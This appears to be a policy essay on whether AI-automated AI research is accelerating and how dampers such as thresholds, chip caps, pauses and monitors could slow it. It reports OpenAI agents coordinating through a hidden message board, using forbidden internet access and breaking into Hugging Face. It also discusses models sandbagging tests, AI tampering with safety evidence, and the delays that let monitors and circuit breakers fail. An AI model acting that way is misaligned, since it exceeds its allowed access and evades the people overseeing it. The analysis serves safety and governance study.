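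Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

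The public benchmark evidence has weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump. If the trend line allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's own estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of method. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the benchmark trend was only the part of METR's evidence it was free to publish, and was never the main part.

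The pace of progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress on most benchmarks without a feedback loop. METR's evidence for a loop depends on its judgement that AI caused the later acceleration, which is the judgement outsiders are least able to examine.

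The result already matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic said it was below this threshold. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed it. The benchmark trend could not have settled whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold, because its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

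AI could account for much of a company's progress even if the pace of that progress stayed constant. If ideas are getting harder to find, the company would need more and more research input to maintain its pace, and AI might be supplying the additional input.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct measure of one part of its progress, the pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

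*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean sevenfold faster progress, because the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses with capability scores, and some of his figures appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

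| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Capabilities therefore improved rapidly by other means in the years when the loss fell slowly, and part of the sevenfold change reflects OpenAI's return to pretraining as a source of gains.

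The measurements also have limits. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord raises the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which might distort comparisons with earlier models. But that change came in 2024, so it can't easily explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

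OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. A company that wanted to advertise self-improving AI would have had a strong reason to claim a larger share for automation. The loss data are therefore strong evidence that pretraining improved faster in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

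### AI on open-ended research

Tests of AI doing research by itself show which parts of the work it can take over. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

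The multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. METR tried a similar task where people had already found most of the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

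GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1%, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

Both tests measure a program's training speed, yet one result looks superhuman and the other modest. The difference fits the model's assumption that improvements become harder to find, and it suggests that no single speed-up should be used to estimate r. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the speedrun test, so the 1.5% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

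Claude has done better on a problem that fewer people have worked on. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

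Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. Anthropic examined 129 cases in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour and asked models to propose a next step instead. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

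Data from everyday work also count against the most dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from figures released by OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks inside those companies than benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle in real work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts he examines predicted. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and many research tasks lack them.

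### Why a faster pace does not prove a gain above 1

Code is an input to research, so producing more of it does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. By Kwa's calculation, an eightfold increase in code can less than double the pace of research. Even a faster pace does not establish that the loop's gain is above 1, because a loop with a lower gain can also amplify progress before settling.

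METR's central estimates illustrate this. Take the old pace of progress as 1 and the new one as 2, and suppose AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Everything else would then have raised the pace to 1.2, and AI's help adds the remaining 0.8. If that help is proportional to the pace of progress, the loop returns 0.8 for a pace of 2, which is a gain of 0.4:

1.2 / (1 − 0.4) = 2

In a loop like this, the pace stays at 2 until something outside the loop, such as more chips or a new training method, raises it again. But the same measurements fit a loop with a gain above 1 whose pace was at 2 in October and still rising. A single comparison between two periods can't distinguish the two loops.

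A pace that kept rising would be better evidence, but only if the other inputs stayed level. By Greenblatt's rule, tripling computing power each year multiplies research speed by about 1.6 a year with no help from AI. Estimating the software loop's gain would require knowing how much of the acceleration remained after subtracting growth in chips, staff and spending, and whether that remainder was growing. Anthropic and OpenAI have much of this information, but the public has very little.

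The gain can also change, as it did at Chernobyl when the operators withdrew the control rods. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising, according to Rodriguez. As that share grows, each improvement in AI contributes more to further research, so a gain of 0.4 measured in October would not be a safe estimate for the following year.

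## Proposals for slowing automated AI research

Human review and long training runs still slow AI research, but the companies doing the research profit from removing these delays. Proposals to slow the research deliberately differ mainly in what they limit.

| Damper | What someone measures | Who acts | How fast | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, or how much progress has sped up | The company | Days to months after a test | Reading the threshold narrowly, or rewriting it |
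| Cap on computing power | Size of training runs, number and location of chips | Governments | Years to set up | Hidden chips, more efficient software |
| Waiting period before release | Results of government tests | A government agency | Weeks | Using the model internally in the meantime |
| Limit on capability growth | Improvement per month or year | A regulator | No faster than it repeats the tests | Holding back on tests, storing up improvements |
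| Coordinated pause | Whether rivals have stopped training | Companies and governments together | Years to prepare, then perhaps days | Secret training |

### How competition weakens a company's brakes

AI companies react to one another as well as to their own results. If one cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs, which puts more pressure on the first. Suppose each of two companies cuts 0.8 weeks of testing for every week the other cuts. The gain for the round trip is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the first company's one-week cut grows to about 2.8 weeks. If each cuts 1.1 weeks instead, the gain is 1.21, and the cuts continue until there is no testing left.

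Those numbers are invented, but companies have written the reaction into their policies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Since February 2026 it has promised only what it expects to achieve regardless of its rivals, and lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but concedes that this had not yet happened. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

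Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the rest. The same feedback could also spread restraint, because a company whose rivals have slowed is under less pressure to hurry. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. But haste spreads more easily than restraint, because a rival's new model is widely reported while its decision to slow research is almost invisible from outside.

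### Company thresholds for AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated AI research has two alternative tests:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The baseline is the rate it would otherwise expect or the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

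In Anthropic's example, the effective size of training runs grows ninefold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold if two years of progress happened in one.

Anthropic says it has crossed this threshold, but crossing it does not oblige the company to slow down. At this level, the company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish risk reports that outsiders review. These steps make a dangerous model easier to detect and harder to steal, but they do not change the gain of the research loop.

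The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. A company at this level should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence, since by then they might be doing much of the safety analysis. Anthropic will not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The evidence for that could be a superhuman research agent, or several months in which OpenAI makes each generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The framework requires adequate safeguards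 before a High model is deployed, and also during development if a model reaches Critical.

A company progressing at twice its old pace would therefore cross Anthropic's line but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* identifies two further weaknesses. Self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside organisation evaluated for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would be good enough at Critical. Because a pause would end once safeguards met that undefined standard, OpenAI could end it whenever it liked.

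In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, a separate category from self-improvement. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern". This doesn't establish whether it has reached High for self-improvement, because the standard for that level is a mid-career engineer, which is higher than an intern. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

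Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, also has two levels. The lower one covers AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The higher one covers AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up of its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, which would put it below both levels. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true, but they show how much a threshold like "substantially faster" depends on the judgment of the company applying it.

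### OpenAI's pause in training

A company can stop its own work within days because it needs nobody else's agreement. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted them one at a time as it judged them safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. On 18 August the largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI studied the behaviour of smaller ones.

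The pause gave OpenAI time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, which OpenAI said came at great cost and delay to its research. The pause was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after concluding that the model might be Critical for cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were ready or competition had cut the pause short. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

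The new monitoring works as a permanent circuit breaker. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but an agent making two calls a second could make 7,200 in the hour before a pause. Monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so it constantly slows research a little.

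The breaker reacts to misbehaviour such as data theft or unauthorised access, so it would not trip if an AI system made research ten times faster without breaking a rule.

### Waiting periods and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any power to license models, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials, acting with few rules and little transparency,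 also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

A delay before release does little to slow automated research, because a company can use a model to work on its successor while customers wait. The delay mainly slows the revenue loop, and it widens the gap between the AI a company uses itself and the AI available to everyone else. If the delay also covered internal use, 30 days would make a six-month research cycle about a sixth longer.

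Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law as of early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how directly they would affect the pace of research.

| Proposal | Main brake | Effect on research inside the company |
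|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Depends on when the regulator steps in |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Slight, if the company can use the model while it waits |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, with government evaluators inside companies | Direct |

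Only the SAFE AI draft proposes limiting the speed of progress, and its evaluators could see models before release. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. In that time, a company that had doubled its pace would make three years' worth of progress at the old rate.

### Limiting growth, or the chips behind it

Anthropic's example shows how a limit on the rate of capability growth might work. If a regulator allowed a company's effective training scale to grow ninefold a year, a company moving at twice that rate would use up its allowance in six months and have to wait for the next one.

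The regulator would need a measure that tracks capability. A limit on pretraining loss, for example, would have allowed all of OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to o3. A company could also make its models underperform on tests. If the limit covered only released models, the company could keep improving unreleased ones and release them all at once when the rule changed.

Computing power is easier to measure, since inspectors can count chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track chips. People could keep using today's AI applications.

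A cap on chips would stop the chip loop and much of the revenue loop, but the software loop can run on chips a company already has. After three doublings of software efficiency, a training run at the cap achieves what used to take eight times as many operations. The cap would be more effective if research turned out to be limited by large experiments. Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous AI research, which is much harder to inspect than chips because some of it needs only a few of them.

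The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests limiting particular activities instead. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, to defences against AI misuse, or to applications for customers. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this approach than it does today.

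The simple software model, in which AI does all the research and r is the returns parameter, gives an estimate of how well this would work. If a company moves half its research capacity to other work, its first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months instead of six. At r = 1.2, though, each further doubling still takes 11% less time than the one before, so a single transfer slows a runaway but doesn't end it. To keep the doubling time constant, the company would have to cut the share of capacity still used for research by another 11% at every doubling.

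### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It said it expected to slow down or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said this would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic considers a pause by one company possible immediately but much less useful, because it would only change who is in front.

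Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed starting instead with the company that has the best model. That company would agree not to use the model for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. This would act directly on the feedback loop and wouldn't need a treaty. However, it would stop the frontier from advancing only until a rival caught up, unless the rule then applied to each new leader. Howard doesn't want AI research to slow down. He objects that Anthropic calls for an option to slow down while using its own best model to go faster.

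On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. By contrast, a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, reproduced by the Center for AI Safety, called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it.

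*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi cites a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, estimating that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously absent.

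On 3 September, five state legislators called on all frontier companies to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The companies would have to keep cooperating until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress in capabilities.

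The legislators sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California. Their one-page statement leaves the companies to decide what to measure, who should verify it and what happens to a company that cheats. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named antitrust as one of the difficulties. A government-backed agreement could provide an exemption, which is a practical reason to involve Washington.

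### The AI Futures Project's plan

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. As Axios' *First look* reports, it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, describes the main steps:

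1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They trace the existing chips from sales records and from the size and electricity use of large data centres. The project expects them to find 98.5%.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.
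4. From the early 2030s they allow AI to improve up to a common ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as able as the best human minds, and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

The plan has an end date partly because 1.5% of the world's chips are missing. After about six doublings of software efficiency, those hidden chips could do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. The project estimates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Going too slowly is also risky because treaties collapse and chips improve until a small laboratory can train a dangerous model.

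Plan A covers detecting cheating in much more detail than making decisions. *AI 2040*, a critique of the plan, calls it half a deal because it has no real decision procedures. Two governments that could see each other's data centres perfectly might still disagree about whether a new model was safe enough to justify raising the ceiling.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that China won't pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this reason in September when he said "We can't pause", adding that nothing else would matter if China overtook the United States in AI. Mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that even American companies would cooperate, and singles out Musk (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Scientific American).

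This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against preparing a joint pause, which is all the July statement requests. The AI Futures Project thinks China might agree to a joint pause because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A leading country can also pause alone without falling behind, if the pause is shorter than its lead and its rivals can't copy its work in the meantime. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists this as one of the project's alternatives, under the name "Burn the Lead".

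AI research is easy to hide, which makes any agreement to slow it harder to trust. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), thinks scattered computing resources, private data centres and research on algorithms are far harder to track than physical sites such as nuclear facilities.

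Large quantities of chips are hard to hide, because they come from few factories and use enormous amounts of electricity. But knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they compute. An idle data centre is easy to recognise, but one that serves customers can use as much electricity as one that trains a forbidden model. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a partial slowdown, but harder to accept. The AI Futures Project thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. IFP wants the government and industry to test it by building a fully verifiable data centre, which would provide useful evidence before anyone relied on a treaty.

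A pause can also make a later runaway faster if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which restrains software while chips keep accumulating. Under that plan, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a software-driven intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

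| If the deal breaks down | Computing power | Speed of an intelligence explosion | One that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| In 2033 | 100 | 25 | About two weeks |
| In 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

Plan A proposes letting the United States and China destroy each other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending an encrypted message to continue. This works like a watchdog timer and has the advantage that no signal is needed to stop the chips.

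Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheater's data centres, since it would lose its own, and a few days of hesitation could be too long. The country would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

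Forethought leans towards the reverse arrangement, which would freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If the deal failed, there would be less computing power to misuse. Governments could also add chips later if the approach proved unsafe, whereas few would agree to scrap chips they had already built. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the arrangement may produce AI whose reasoning is harder to read. Forethought's case for starting with the option that is easier to reverse is persuasive, especially since nobody has yet tested the threat Plan A depends on.

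Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth. The length of the delay depends on the proposal. A threshold that nobody crosses would delay little, and IFP's version would move resources towards applications that people can use. As Rodriguez and Cox point out, the economy would still roughly double every year under Plan A. This will not persuade anyone who finds such growth implausible, and thezvi, who takes the plan seriously, considers its economic forecasts too optimistic. But people who expect AI to improve slowly have less to fear from a limit on rapid improvement, because it would rarely apply.

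Leading companies might gain from a slowdown that preserved their lead. Anthropic made its June call days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its strong position with business customers. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* suspected the July signatories of similar motives. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said the companies "could just stop". Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

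The companies' motives matter less than who would have to slow down. The objection that a slowdown protects the leading companies applies most strongly to a general pause, because a freeze at present capabilities would preserve the current ranking. A threshold that only the most advanced models can cross would restrain the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up. It would also be a fair test of the companies' sincerity, by showing whether they support binding outside checks on their own research while they are ahead.

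## Where in a loop a damper can act, and what defeats it

A forwarding limit, a trading pause and a law on AI research all damp feedback loops, but at different points. In most loops, a person or program measures something and acts on the measurement to pursue an objective. The action has a strength and speed, uses resources and travels through connections between systems, and somebody usually has the authority to change it. A damper can act at any of these points.

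| Point | Example | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Correcting crime records for how often police patrol each area | Some data from every area | It removes one known bias and leaves others |
| Objective | Ranking posts partly by users' survey ratings | A measure close to what people really want | The new measure drifts or gets gamed too |
| Gain | WhatsApp's forwarding limit | A step that every message must pass through | People copy the text or use larger groups |
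| Speed | The five-second pause in E-mini trading | Buyers who can use the extra time | Traders rush to act before a halt (the magnet effect) |
| Resources | A budget of 500 calls for an agent | A total that covers everything the agent starts | New helpers bring fresh budgets |
| Connections | A gateway that checks each agent's identity | No other way through | Someone overlooks a second route |
| People who decide | The SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth | Information, legal power and time | The decision comes too late |

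If one damper fails, another at a different point in the loop can still work, because they fail for different reasons. For example, a call budget still stops an agent after its monitor has missed a problem.

Hendrycks suggests choosing among such points using the environmental scientist Donella Meadows's list of twelve "leverage points", ordered roughly from least to most effective. Adjusting numbers, such as tax rates, ranks near the bottom, delays and feedback loops in the middle, and rules and goals higher up. By this ranking, changing what a recommender system maximises should achieve more than adjusting a cap on one topic. That is often true, but not when the loop gain is close to 1. Changing one number can then lower the gain from 1.05 to 0.95, which ends a runaway without changing anyone's goals.

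### How much growth a delay allows

If a process doubles every D and something stops it after a time T, it has grown by:

growth = 2^(T/D)

A one-hour delay can allow more growth than an 18-month delay if the loop doubles fast enough. A fleet of agents that doubles every 10 minutes doubles six times in an hour, growing 64-fold. A capability that doubles every six months doubles three times, growing eightfold, in the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI draft would take to come into effect.

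T includes every delay before the damper takes effect. Suppose the fleet's monitor takes five minutes to raise an alert. Someone opens it 15 minutes later, takes 20 minutes to diagnose the problem and 15 to get permission to act, and the shutdown takes another five. The fleet grows 64-fold in that hour. If managers give permission in advance, it grows about 23-fold, and if the alert triggers the shutdown automatically, it only doubles.

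Leveson warns that an emergency may leave no time to assess the situation, diagnose the fault and work out the right action, so she recommends preparing and practising procedures beforehand. Organisations may also need to identify a point of no return, after which people should stop trying to recover the system and concentrate on limiting the damage.

The longest part of T can be the time information takes to reach the right person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the timeline of the July break-in. Agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed such messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, the day a security alert exposed the activity.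 A faster off switch would have barely shortened the seven weeks between late May and 19 July. It would matter much more after the break-in began, since the agents went from finding Hugging Face passwords to controlling groups of its servers in about two days.

Whether a person can be the damper depends on how fast the process grows and how much growth is tolerable. If the limit is a hundredfold increase, the person has 6.6 doubling times to act.

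| Doubling time | Time to grow 100-fold | What can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7 seconds | Inherent feedback, a permanent limit or a very fast automatic breaker |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | An automatic breaker |
| 10 minutes | 66 minutes | An automatic hold, followed by a decision from staff on duty |
| 1 day | 6.6 days | Staff and senior managers |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | A regulator, or a new law if legislators start early |

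These times start when the growth starts, so a process that nobody notices until it has grown 50-fold leaves only one more doubling.

Holding an unstable process steady takes faster reactions than stopping it once. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein 2003, based on a 1989 lecture) explains this with a broomstick balanced on the hand. Shorter sticks topple faster, and people find sticks under about 45 centimetres much harder to balance. For aircraft, Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the controls respond dependably, should be at least ten times the rate at which the aircraft diverges.

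This means, roughly, that a controller must keep up with changes that take about a seventh of a doubling time, which is about 90 seconds for the fleet of agents and 26 days for the capability that doubles every six months. A regulator that met every three months might halt such a capability but could hardly hold it at a chosen level.

Equipment can act too slowly to stop a runaway loop, even if people react quickly. Stein estimates a growth rate for the final surge at Chernobyl that implies a doubling about every 0.4 seconds. A 3-metre stick topples at a similar rate, but people can balance it because their hands move fast enough. The reactor's emergency rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, enough time for about 45 doublings at that rate.

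A late damper may also be too weak. Every real correction has a maximum strength, so an unstable system can recover only from deviations below a certain size. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% a round and the damper can remove at most 1 unit a round:

next deviation = 1.2 × present deviation − 1

With the damper on, a deviation of 4 shrinks to 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27 over three rounds and eventually disappears, while a deviation of 6 grows to 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73. Deviations below 5 shrink and those above 5 grow. If an operator waits two rounds before switching the damper on, a deviation of 4 grows to 5.76, which is too large for the damper to reverse.

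Human review can slow down when it is most needed. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight may saturate faster than people can intervene. A reviewer who needs two minutes per alert can handle 30 an hour. If a growing group of agents produces 40 an hour, the backlog reaches 80 after an eight-hour shift, and a new alert waits two hours and 40 minutes. The delay grows with the number of agents, so corrections are more likely to come late.

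### What nobody measures

A controller can't correct what it doesn't measure, and sometimes it measures something that only resembles the condition it is meant to detect. Hendrycks describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, in 1999. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect the landing so that software could switch off the engines. Every component worked as its designers intended, but the legs produced the same signal when they unfolded during the descent, so the software switched off the engines too early and the craft crashed.

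Measuring the wrong thing can make a system harder to control, even if the measurement is accurate. Lecture slides from Caltech give the example of balancing a stick, which is harder when the person watches a point nearer the hand instead of the tip. Similarly, an AI company could monitor the rate at which agents start new agents, which can reveal a runaway within minutes, or the bill for their computing time, which may arrive weeks later.

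### Measurements that become targets

According to profserious in *10 (+1) Lessons from Systems Dynamics & Control*, once people use a measurement to make decisions, the system begins to optimise the measurement instead of what it was meant to represent. This is known as Goodhart's law.

A safety score can overstate a model's safety even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score. If real differences in safety and random errors in the test contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average is luck. Testing more versions raises the winning score, but about half of the advantage is still error.

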